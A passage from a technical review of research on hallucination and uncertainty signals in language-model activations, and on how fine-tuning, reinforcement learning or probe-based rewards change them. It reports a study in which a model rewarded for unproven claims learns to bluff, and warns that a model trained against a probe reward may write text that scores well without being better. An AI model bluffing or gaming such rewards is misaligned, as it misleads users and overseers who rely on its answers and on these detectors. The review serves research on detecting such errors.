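| Answer to another question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contradictory repetition | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
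| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The scores are much better at detecting a malformed answer than a false one. The hidden and attention scores pick out irrelevant answers, and matrix entropy picks out incoherent ones. Wrong numbers are easy to detect only within some subjects. The hidden score detected gross multiplication errors very well but had an AUROC of 0.53 on counting errors.

The formulas probably explain part of this pattern, through effects that don't require the model to be uncertain. Matrix entropy can rise with answer length, and the most severe form of the incoherent answer is much longer because it repeats the template four times. Cutting an answer short can lower matrix entropy. On multiplication, matrix entropy separated both faults from correct answers almost perfectly but in opposite directions, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.00. Repetition should lower the hidden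 score because repeated tokens have similar activations.

Only the inserted modifier was meant to represent low confidence, but it's an imperfect test. The two milder versions add "probably" or "maybe", while the most severe adds "not", which makes a correct statement false. Even so, the pooled AUROCs stayed below 0.70, and Yeats and colleagues conclude that the scores don't correlate strongly with verbal confidence. The word "maybe" in a model's input doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain.

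Subjects differ in how much their scores vary as well as in their typical scores. The hidden score and matrix entropy varied far more on counting than on multiplication. To correct for these differences, Yeats and colleagues compared each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, scored all six copies, and computed

$$f^{*} = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $f$ is the score of the original answer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, and a wrong one should not. On the smallest errors, with all subjects pooled, this raised the AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

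So the raw scores contain information about which answer is right, but differences between subjects obscure it. The formula suggests that the correction might also help after training, since any drift that shifts or rescales all seven scores equally cancels out of $f^{*}$, but Yeats and colleagues tested only one unchanged model. The method also needs someone to locate the answer and produce plausible alternatives, which is simple for numbers and harder for prose. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the smallest counting errors were off by one, and the altered copies of those wrong counts always included the right one. However, the corrected hidden score also separated larger errors from correct counts well.

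A more basic limitation is that the model didn't write any of these answers. Yeats and colleagues consider the resulting activations a reasonable substitute for those of natural hallucinations, but the two may differ. A model that reads a wrong date for a famous battle may have a settled answer of its own, in which case a high score reflects a conflict between the text and what the model has learned rather than uncertainty about the date. When the model writes a wrong date itself, it has usually given that date a fairly high probability, so there may be less conflict to detect.

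### A shift in the average activation

Most of these measures assume that activations spread out when something is wrong. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, looked for the difference between true and hallucinated text and found it mainly in the average position of the activations. They gave three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters supplied answers from three datasets, and kept the activation of each text's last token. If $\mu_0$ is the average activation for factual texts and $\mu_1$ the average for hallucinated ones, the mean shift is

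$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Scoring each text by its position along $\delta$ alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834. An ordinary linear probe that used every dimension reached 0.928, and one with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952. When Lee and colleagues removed $\delta$ from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.499, even though this direction accounts for less than 3 percent of the activations' total variance.

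The fall to 0.499 is less informative than it looks, because removing $\delta$ gives the two groups the same average in every direction. That leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use, however different the groups' spreads are. Lee and colleagues also report correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the two groups' 20 largest eigenvalues. But correlation ignores scale, so it could be 1 even if one group were twice as spread out as the other. Their results from a small neural network trained on the same activations are better evidence. The network could have used differences in spread, but its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of the linear probe's.

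Shifting every point by $\delta$ doesn't change the points' distances from their centre, so a centred measure of spread would not detect the shift. The hidden score and matrix entropy don't subtract the centre, so the shift can raise or lower them, depending on whether $\delta$ points with or against the existing average. Lee and colleagues measured spread across different texts, so spread across the tokens of one text, or across several answers to one question, could still carry a signal.

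In the closest comparison, Peleg and colleagues also measured spread across questions and did find more of it for invented authors than for Harry Potter. They compared known subjects with unknown ones, whereas Lee and colleagues compared true statements with false ones. The two results are compatible if missing knowledge spreads activations out and falsehood shifts their mean. Only missing knowledge counts as uncertainty in this report, so the mean shift would then be a better indicator of whether a statement is true than of whether the model is uncertain.

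Lee and colleagues also tested two geometric scores on their data. EigenScore averaged 0.565, and the hidden score from Sriramanan and colleagues got exactly 0.500 on all three datasets. A result that exact suggests the hidden score had the same value for every text. That could easily happen, because the comparison used one stored activation per text and the hidden score needs one per token. The 0.500 results shouldn't count as evidence that the hidden score fails.

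The direction of the mean shift was nearly unrelated from one dataset to another. The average cosine similarity was about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues applied the direction from supplied answers to 817 answers that the model had generated, and the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A reading that works on supplied text may therefore be largely unrelated to what happens when a model makes its own mistakes.

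### Scores on the model's own answers

The source of the answers also explains why probes far outperform geometric scores in some comparisons. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models with weights compressed to 4 bits. Across four datasets, linear probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while EigenScore had AUROCs between 0.433 and 0.529.

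EigenScore could hardly have done better on this test, because it samples new answers from the question alone. Each question came with one true and one false answer, so both members of a pair get essentially the same score. Aiersilan acknowledges this and attributes the poor result to the protocol, not the method. The probes' perfect scores also deserve some caution. They came from a synthetic dataset of 400 items built from only 78 facts, and the split between training and test items balanced the labels but did not separate the facts, so the same fact could appear in both.

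Aiersilan also tried attention entropy, which measures how widely the last token of an answer spreads its attention. It reached 0.866 to 0.941 on a dataset that puts a supporting passage before each question, and 0.489 to 0.774 on the other datasets. The best results came from the first layer, where the model has processed very little. The score may simply reflect whether the answer's words appear in the passage.

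OpenHalDet is a fairer test because Li and colleagues scored answers that the model generated. Its only measure of spread is EigenScore. The table compares EigenScore with two scores based on output probabilities, one that compares the wording of sampled answers, and two small neural-network probes, SAPLMA and MIND. Self-evaluation asks the model whether its own answer is correct. The numbers are AUROCs averaged over the question-answering datasets.

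| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.594 | 0.598 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND probe | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |

The probes still scored highest, but their lead was much smaller than on supplied answers, and EigenScore came last on all four models. EigenScore did better on some other tasks, such as mathematics with Qwen3-14B, where it scored 0.820, compared with 0.772 for SAPLMA and 0.776 for perplexity. But comparing the wording of the sampled answers gave 0.824 on the same task, so reading the activations added nothing. On summaries, EigenScore scored between 0.50 and 0.54.

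These averages don't show that the probes had an advantage over EigenScore. Li and colleagues trained the probes, but not EigenScore, on 60 percent of each dataset and tested the probes on questions from the same dataset, so the probes could score higher just by detecting hard questions.

In contrast, *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found that output probabilities scored higher than probes. The team trained linear probes on 500 TriviaQA questions for each of seven models. On the two largest, the best probes scored 0.660 and 0.671, while the probability the model gave its own answer scored 0.761 and 0.752. The paper's text gives the larger gap as 0.157, but its table gives 0.101. The probes had fewer training examples than in a typical benchmark and read only the first few positions of each answer, which may explain some of the difference.

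Before the model had written any of its answer, the probes had an AUROC of 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B, slightly higher than four tokens later. This early signal is weak, but it must reflect something about the question, such as its difficulty or the model's lack of an answer, because the model has not yet written any false text that could cause it.

Answer length is another possible shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the average length of several sampled answers matches or beats EigenScore on several datasets. On its Llama model, EigenScore averaged 0.747, effective rank 0.678 and perplexity 0.784. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found no consistent dependence on length among the uncertainty estimators it tested, but it did find that longer answers were wrong more often. For one model, the hallucination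 rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of answers to 0.85 in the longest. When errors increase this much with length, any score that grows with length will look like a good detector. Training often changes answer length, so a geometric score should be compared with length alone both before and after training.

There is some evidence that detectors track uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Their average score was highest, at 0.61, on questions where the model's answers were never correct but sometimes expressed doubt. It was 0.54 for errors that persisted under every rewording and 0.43 for errors that some rewording corrected. The paper treats this as a failure because it defines hallucination as confident error, but the result is closer to a success for measuring uncertainty. The differences are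 modest, though, and the scores varied widely between detectors. When the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, the detectors missed half of the persistent errors that the model still stated with confidence.

### When the model reasons first

A model's errors can become harder to detect without any change to its weights. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, asked models to reason step by step before answering. On a set of school science questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.5 to 97.7 percent. But the probability of the chosen answer became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.860 to 0.774. The model had become more confident in both its correct answers and its remaining errors.

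Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors with four models, four datasets, three reasoning prompts and two ways of marking answers. The AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations. They conclude that reasoning broadly harms detection, and that methods based on internal states are among the more vulnerable.

The paper's own counts suggest a milder effect on geometric scores. Adding up its table of declines shows that, out of 96 combinations per detector, the hidden score fell in 53, EigenScore in 48 and the attention score in 41, compared with 64 for perplexity. About half would fall by chance if reasoning made no difference, so there is little sign of a general loss for the three geometric scores. These counts ignore the size of each change, and a few large falls could still matter. EigenScore may be sturdier because it compares several answers. In one example, a model confidently gave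 the wrong title for an actor's first film, but 3 of 15 sampled answers were right, so the samples still showed disagreement.

Step-by-step reasoning changed the scores more clearly than the rankings. The hidden and attention scores of wrong answers bunched together and shifted towards values that normally indicate a correct answer, so a frozen reader would miss more errors even where the ranking was no worse. Reasoning also corrects some mistakes, and the remaining ones may be those the model made with high confidence even without reasoning, which could explain part of the change. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for reasoning, the scores were already bunched together when Cheng and colleagues didn't prompt it to reason. This could mean that training on reasoning has the same effect as the prompt, but they didn't compare the model with a version that lacked that training.

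### Does changing the signal change the answer?

A signal plays a causal role if changing it changes what the model does. This matters when a model is trained against the signal, because training could change a signal that only accompanies uncertainty and leave the uncertainty in place. Roy and colleagues tested for a causal role by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates. They used the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, and added it at one layer, just before the first token of the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

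Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with hallucination, or that a change at one layer and one position may be too limited. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also a poor test of whether the direction encodes uncertainty. If it does, steering along it should make the model hedge, abstain or commit more readily, but steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers, so a change from a confident error to "I don't know" would have counted as no effect.

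The complete absence of corrections is odd, because each model had between about 180 and 450 wrong answers and ordinary variation usually fixes some mistakes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, about 62 percent of the errors disappeared under some rewording or change of sampling, although the models there were larger. Roy and colleagues also found no corrections when they sampled answers at random. The steering may have hardly changed the text, or it may have damaged the text so badly that no correct answer could appear.

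Lee and colleagues did find an effect with the same kind of vector. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, pushing Qwen2.5-7B along the hallucination direction made it less truthful, and removing that direction made it more truthful. They compared the results with ten random directions. The task was easier because the right answer was among the options and the model only had to prefer it. The two experiments' results can both hold if the direction affects which statement a model favours but doesn't help it recall a missing fact.

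Both experiments studied a linear direction estimated from labelled examples, and neither deliberately changed a spectral score. Adding one vector to an answer's activations mainly moves their average, while a spectral score also depends on how the activations are spread around that average. To test whether the spread plays a causal role, an experimenter would have to widen or narrow it while keeping the average fixed, then check whether the model hedges or abstains more often.

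## Does ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning change them?

Ordinary training changes a model's activations even when nobody computes an uncertainty score, but the measured size of the change varies widely. In some experiments, the direction separating two kinds of input barely turns. In another, the average cosine between the old and new directions is 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Most of these experiments tracked the kind of direction that a linear probe uses. Far fewer computed a spectral measure before and after training, and none of those below computed EigenScore.

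### How far activations move

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, reports the largest change. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint that someone else had trained with GRPO on GSM8K. Both models read 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. At each of the 28 layers, Nabi took the activation of the last prompt token and computed the direction from the average factual question to the average reasoning problem. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 and fell to 0.173 near layer 15. Nabi also measured representation drift without using the labels, by comparing each prompt's activation $h$ in the two models:

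$$\mathrm{drift} \;=\; 1-\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(h_{\text{before}}(x),\,h_{\text{after}}(x)\big)\big]$$

Drift rose from 0.013 at the first layer to 0.511 at the last.

These numbers come from a single pair of models, and Nabi didn't control the training. If the checkpoint's developer started from a different version of Qwen3-0.6B, the measured drift would include that difference. The two groups of prompts also differ in vocabulary. A classifier using only weighted word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.991, so the direction may reflect mathematical wording more than reasoning.

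Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found that training barely rotated the activation direction they measured. They studied what a model does when a passage in the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorised. Their direction runs from the average activation when the model follows its memory to the average when it follows the passage, at layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. During 800 steps of DPO, the share of clear-cut answers that followed the passage rose from 0.58 to 0.96, with about nine-tenths of the gain in the first 160 steps. The cosine with the original direction stayed between 0.968 and 0.980 at the five checkpoints they measured, so a large change in behaviour doesn't require a large change in direction. Across four of the trained models, the cosine ranged from 0.915 to 0.984.

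Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, describe each concept by the average direction of its activations, their widest angle from that average, and the range of their lengths. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2-VL with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Almost all the movement in the average directions was in the last layer, where they shifted by a cosine distance of only about 0.026. They separately trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 750 steps with GRPO, a newer method, and followed 18 mathematical concepts at five layers. Most hardly changed. The clearest exception was the word "minute", whose widest angle in the last tracked layer shrank from a cosine distance of 0.711 to 0.594. This figure depends on the single most distant example, and with 90 combinations of concept and layer, a few large changes could arise by chance.

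In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated each kind of training with different random seeds to test how much of such a change a second run would reproduce. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a small number of active features from a list of 32,768. On 500 passages of general text, they recorded which features at layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B were active together with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the fraction of their combined links that only one of them has.

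Supervised fine-tuning for 29 steps moved the models a distance of 0.057 to 0.062 from the base model, compared with 0.034 to 0.038 between pairs of runs. The result held on Llama-3.1-8B. For DPO, the distance from the base was borderline relative to the variation between runs. GRPO runs were 0.034 to 0.039 from the base and 0.035 to 0.039 from one another, so their shift could not be distinguished from run-to-run variation, although GRPO improved accuracy on its task.

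Chen, Le and colleagues call the GRPO result a non-detection, because there could still be a change that all the runs share. There may be one, since the runs are no further from one another than from the base model, and they should be if each had moved away from it independently. This inference relies on how distances usually behave, and the seeds, training lengths and rewards all varied within this group.

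| Study | Training | What the study compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi | GRPO, public checkpoint | Reasoning–recall direction, all layers | Mean cosine 0.453 |
| Gupta and Gupta | DPO, 800 steps | Passage–memory direction, layer 21 | Cosine 0.968 to 0.980 |
| Tang and colleagues | PPO | Average direction of each visual concept, five layers | Cosine about 0.974 in the last layer, closer to 1 elsewhere |
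| Chen, Le and colleagues | Supervised, 29 steps | Links between features | Distance 0.057 to 0.062, noise 0.034 to 0.038 |
| Chen, Le and colleagues | GRPO, 100 to 300 steps | Links between features | Distance 0.034 to 0.039, noise 0.035 to 0.039 |

### What could reconcile the measurements

Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Activations in a layer usually share a large component regardless of the input. The average direction that Tang and colleagues track includes this component, so it can barely change while the difference between two concepts rotates. Nabi's directions, and those of Gupta and Gupta, are differences between averages, which cancel the shared component. However, Nabi's drift measure doesn't cancel it and still reached 0.511, so the metrics can't fully explain the disagreement.

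The choice of concept and token position probably also matters. Nabi's checkpoint had been trained on GSM8K, which also supplied some of the reasoning prompts. Nabi read the activation at the last prompt token, which the model uses to choose the first token of its reply. If training changes how replies begin, it has to change that activation, especially in the last layer, where Nabi found the most drift. This fits the earlier finding in *Represented but misread* that training reorganised information mainly at the position where the answer forms. Gupta and Gupta also read the last position, but in a layer chosen because a probe worked especially well there, whereas Nabi averaged over all layers, including the middle ones where the cosine was lowest.

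The amount of training is harder to compare. Gupta and Gupta trained lightly with GRPO, using 200 steps, a learning rate of 0.000003 and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This barely changed how often the model followed the passage. But the number of steps alone explains little. Tang and colleagues found most of their concepts still in place after 750 steps of GRPO, and in Chen, Le and colleagues' experiments, DPO moved the model about as far in 12 steps as in 60.

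Full-scale training moves the links much further. Chen, Le and colleagues also measured Tulu 3, a series of public models trained in stages from Llama-3.1-8B. The supervised stage moved the links by 0.331, about seven times as far as their own short run on the same base model. DPO then added 0.204, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with GRPO added 0.094. They had only one model per stage, so they couldn't measure the noise directly, but most of the movement clearly came before reinforcement learning.

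Nobody has varied concept, layer, learning rate and length one at a time, so this reconciliation remains a hypothesis. The simplest guess is that Nabi's two models are separated by more training than the others. Measurement error can also be large. Chen, Le and colleagues found that rebuilding the same graph on a different type of GPU altered it about as much as changing the random seed did, and they withdrew an earlier claim that DPO's effect grew with the number of steps.

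### Whether the information stays readable

A direction can rotate without the model losing the information it encodes. A probe refitted on Nabi's GRPO model still had an AUROC of 1.00. Nabi didn't report how the original direction performed on that model, so the result doesn't show whether a frozen reader would still work.

A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends on how strong the signal was to begin with. Suppose both groups of activations are normally distributed and spread equally in every direction. If the difference between their averages now has cosine $\rho$ with the frozen direction, then

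$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{frozen}} \;=\; \Phi\big(\rho\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{refitted}})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a cosine of 0.45, a refitted AUROC of 0.9999 corresponds to a frozen one of 0.95, which would still be useful. But 0.80, a more typical value for hallucination probes on a model's own answers, corresponds to 0.65. With Gupta and Gupta's lowest DPO cosine, 0.968, it would only fall to 0.79. Real activations spread much more in some directions than in others, and earlier work on unsafe requests found that the angle was a poor predictor of whether a frozen probe still worked. Even so, near-perfect contrasts such as Nabi's probably make frozen readers look sturdier than they would be for uncertainty.

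Gupta and Gupta tested their original direction on the trained models by steering. Subtracting it from the DPO model's activations reduced the share of answers that followed the passage to 0.425, compared with 0.701 when subtracting random directions of the same length. The original direction therefore still affected the trained model. But the model also gave more answers that didn't clearly follow either source, so part of the drop may reflect less decisive answers rather than more answers from memory.

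*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on recognising unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer HotpotQA questions, which require several facts, and the model became much worse at declining questions it couldn't answer. They then fitted linear probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, where the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise. Probes fitted on the fine-tuned model separated them well at every layer, and so did probes fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. They conclude that fine-tuning damages the expression of "I don't know" rather than the knowledge behind it.

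They also report that the model's honesty recovered after only 60 training steps on examples of appropriate refusal, but the model may mostly have learned to refuse more often. In their final results on FalseQA, this training raised the F1 score from 56.5 to 68.6. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are right, so a model that refused everything would score 66.7 if half the questions were unanswerable. The gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points.

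The frozen probes don't have this problem, but they don't quite detect uncertainty. Their labels mark whether a question has a false premise, which doesn't depend on what the model knows. A probe could succeed by recognising odd questions, such as one about the eggs of a mammal that doesn't lay any. Shi and colleagues' result therefore shows that a related signal survived supervised fine-tuning, but not that the model's doubt about its own answers did.

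Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide a more demanding test in *Honesty Is a Race*, because their reward pushed the model's answers directly against what the probe measures. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. The model received a reward of $b$ for claiming without proof that the conclusion follows, whether or not it does. It received $r$ for saying that the conclusion doesn't follow and listing everything that does, but only if a program accepted the list. In one set of runs, $b$ was 0.6 and $r$ was 0.621. The model's lists initially passed 77 percent of the time, so attempting the honest answer earned about 0.48 on average, less than the 0.6 for the unproven claim. By step 40, the model gave the honest answer on at most 2 percent of the problems where that answer was correct.

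Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of problem. On ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the frozen probe still had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, although its original threshold misclassified most of the cases that the models bluffed on. The same direction still carried information about which conclusions follow, even though the models' answers no longer reflected it.

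The ranking could survive for either of two reasons. The model may still compute the truth but not use it in its answer. Or it may bluff on every problem but with slightly less confidence when the bluff is wrong, and the probe may pick up what remains of that difference. The experiment used one model, one artificial task and proofs two levels deep, and the probe detects a fact about the problem rather than uncertainty.

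In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons, the units inside each layer whose outputs add up to a change in the activation. They trained sparse classifiers on six instruction-tuned models to detect hallucinations from each neuron's contribution, and these relied on fewer than one neuron in a thousand. They then applied the classifiers to the corresponding base models. The AUROC was above chance for every model on all three datasets, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. Tuning had also changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of most neurons.

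This transfer runs from the tuned model back to its base, but it still suggests that the signal exists before instruction tuning and survives it. The signal may not be one of uncertainty, however. Gao and colleagues trained the classifier only on questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, which excludes most questions on which sampled answers disagree. Amplifying the neurons also made the models more willing to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions, so the neurons may track a tendency to comply more than a lack of knowledge.

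### Spectral measures before and after training

The evidence above concerns labelled directions and neurons. The most direct comparison for a spectral measure comes from *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three base Qwen models and their post-trained versions a stream of tokens from an artificial process that moves between hidden states. To predict the next token well, a model must track how probable each hidden state is. This set of probabilities, the *belief state*, is a kind of uncertainty that the researchers could calculate exactly.

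Effective rank in the later half of the network was 12 to 19 percent lower in the post-trained models. Linear probes could still read the belief state almost as well as before, with the best $R^2$, the share of variance they explained, changing by at most 0.05. The lower effective rank was therefore not a sign of greater certainty. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* compared eight model pairs and likewise found that tuned models usually used fewer directions. Neither comparison separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The uncertainty in the first comparison also concerns an artificial stream rather than missing knowledge.

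Li, Zheng and colleagues took small transformers trained from scratch and trained them further with an objective that ignored part of the belief state. They then checked whether that part was still readable, whether the model's decisions still depended on it, and how much of the activations' variance it took up. After supervised fine-tuning, the component that affects the next token was 98 percent as readable as before, but decisions were only 15 percent as sensitive to the ignored part, which took up 13 percent of its former share of the variance. Across all experiments, that share fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and 153 of these kept at least 90 percent of the readability. The information disappeared only after 50,000 steps of strong weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller.

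The spectrum is a poor guide to lost information because it can change without changing what the model computes. If we multiply every activation in a layer by an invertible matrix $G$, and the next step of the network begins by multiplying by $G^{-1}$, the model computes exactly the same function, but the covariance of the layer's activations changes from $\Sigma$ to $G\Sigma G^{\top}$. We can choose $G$ to give the new covariance any non-negative eigenvalues, as long as the number of non-zero ones stays the same. Training doesn't produce arbitrary choices of $G$, but it can shrink activations along some directions and compensate later in the network.

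This shrinking can also make a probe miss information that is still present. Li, Zheng and colleagues scaled one component of an exactly encoded belief state to 3 percent of its size. An ordinary linear probe still explained 95.4 percent of the component's variance, but a probe with a penalty on large weights explained only 13.9 percent. Many hallucination probes use such a penalty, so a poor result after refitting doesn't prove that the information is gone.

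### When sampled answers become more alike

The formulas for EigenScore and effective rank imply that both should fall when a model's sampled answers become more alike, even if each answer's activation stays the same. In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten samples contain four different answers, which appear four, three, two and one times. All activations have length 1, and they are identical for identical answers and perpendicular for different ones. The non-zero eigenvalues are then 4, 3, 2 and 1. With the constant of 0.001 that Chen and colleagues use in *INSIDE*, EigenScore is −3.83, and the effective rank is 3.9.

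If reinforcement learning makes the model give one answer nine times and another once, EigenScore falls to −5.31 and effective rank to 1.8. None of these studies measured either score across sampled answers before and after reinforcement learning, so it is an inference that the training has this effect.

There is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the strongest single component of the weight change from reinforcement learning. Adding only that component to the base model significantly reduced the number of tokens that differed from the model's most probable choice. The paper also reports that the base model assigned about the same probability to reasoning text generated after reinforcement learning as to text generated before it, but much lower probability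 to text generated after supervised fine-tuning or distillation. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on text that was already likely under the base model.

Li, Zheng and colleagues show that training can narrow a model's choices even between answers that earn the same reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B base models to predict the next letter in a stream, with a reward that depended only on which group the letter belonged to. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training multiplied the log-odds between letters in the same group by 10 to 20. A tenfold increase in log-odds turns a 60 to 40 preference into about 98 to 2. Ten samples would then nearly all be the same letter, although the model had learned nothing that favoured it over the other.

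A penalty for leaving the original model prevents this in the long run. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model and $q(a)$ the expected reward of answer $a$, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}$$

Two answers with the same expected reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. In the runs with the penalty, the log-odds first overshot and then returned to their original values.

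When a model never finds the right answer, all its guesses get zero reward, so the formula leaves their proportions unchanged and the disagreement among them should survive. When the model sometimes finds the right answer, that answer gains probability and disagreement falls, as it should. This is encouraging for uncertainty signals, though none of these studies tested it on factual questions. Without the penalty, GRPO still doesn't directly change the proportions on a question where every guess gets the same reward, but updates from other questions can change them, and nothing restores them. According to Li, Zheng and colleagues, most current training recipes leave the penalty out.

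Narrowing also varies between training recipes. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares five vision-language models that different teams trained with reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one test of spatial reasoning, the entropy over the answer tokens ranged from 0.000024 in Vision-R1 to 10.80 in SpaceR, although their accuracies were similar, at 54 and 57 percent. SpaceR's entropy is oddly high for a model that accurate. The comparison also omits the original Qwen model's entropy, so it can't show how much each recipe narrowed the outputs.

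Some of the certainty depends on the written reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues made the models skip their reasoning, entropy rose for all five models on all four datasets where they measured it. In Video-R1, it rose from 0.26 to 3.05 on the same spatial test. A model that looks certain after reasoning may therefore still show uncertainty when it answers immediately, so comparisons before and after training need to use the same prompt format.

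Training can also make disagreement between sampled answers more informative. Models often repeat nearly the same wrong answer in every sample. Semantic entropy misses these errors because it groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) fine-tuned models to give more varied answers, using either supervised examples or DPO. Afterwards, hallucinated answers were less likely to have low semantic entropy, and detection improved. EigenScore should also benefit if the added variety appears mainly on questions the model can't answer. If it appears equally on questions the model can answer, the score will rise everywhere and the ranking won't improve.

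## What happens when an internal uncertainty score is used as a reward?

Ordinary training doesn't push a model to change its uncertainty score, but using a detached score as a reward does, through the text the model writes. The model may learn to write text that scores well but is no better than before. The largest experiment of this kind computed the reward from a frozen copy of the original model, so that drift in the trained model's activations would not affect it.

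### Rewarding corrections

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own factual errors. They used about 20,000 prompts that call for long answers with many checkable facts. The original model answered each prompt up to four times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about five million claims and checked each one twice by web search. About 23 percent of the claims were unsupported. The team used these labels, and similar ones for attempted corrections, to train four probes, which are small neural networks rather than linear probes or spectral measures.

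Each round of training had four steps:

1. A localisation probe reads the activations at layer 20 and marks which neighbouring tokens belong to the same claim, such as a name, a date or a citation.
2. A classification probe reads layers 20 and 30 across the claim and estimates the probability that it is unsupported. The pipeline flags the claim if this is at least 0.7. On held-out answers from the original model, the probe's AUROC was 0.94.
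3. In a separate context, the model in training has to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. The frozen original model reads the continuation. One probe on its activations estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error, and another estimates the probability that a retraction withdrew the right claim.

The original model also judged whether each continuation was readable and specific. Unreadable text received a reward of −0.2, and vague text or a decision to maintain the claim received 0. Otherwise the reward was the probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Rewards for retractions were scaled down to at most about 0.62 because retractions are easier. Training compared 32 continuations for each claim and ran for 360 steps, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

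The model learned to retract false claims long before it learned to correct them. By step 60, it correctly retracted about 50 percent of the false claims that the probe flagged and corrected fewer than 3 percent. An adjustable penalty on retractions then pushed it towards a mix of 60 percent corrections and 40 percent retractions. By step 360, it retracted 36 percent of the flagged false claims and corrected 17 percent.

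The classification probe is the closest this experiment has to an uncertainty score, but it was only used to select the claims. The reward came from the two probes that grade continuations. Training therefore put direct pressure on the signals for whether a correction looks successful, and only indirect pressure on the signal for unsupported claims.

### Where the 58 percent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations when the trained model works with the probes and picks the best of 32 continuations. Their detailed results show where it comes from, in average unsupported claims per answer:

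| Setting | Unsupported claims | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, corrections kept out of the answer | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, corrections placed in the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

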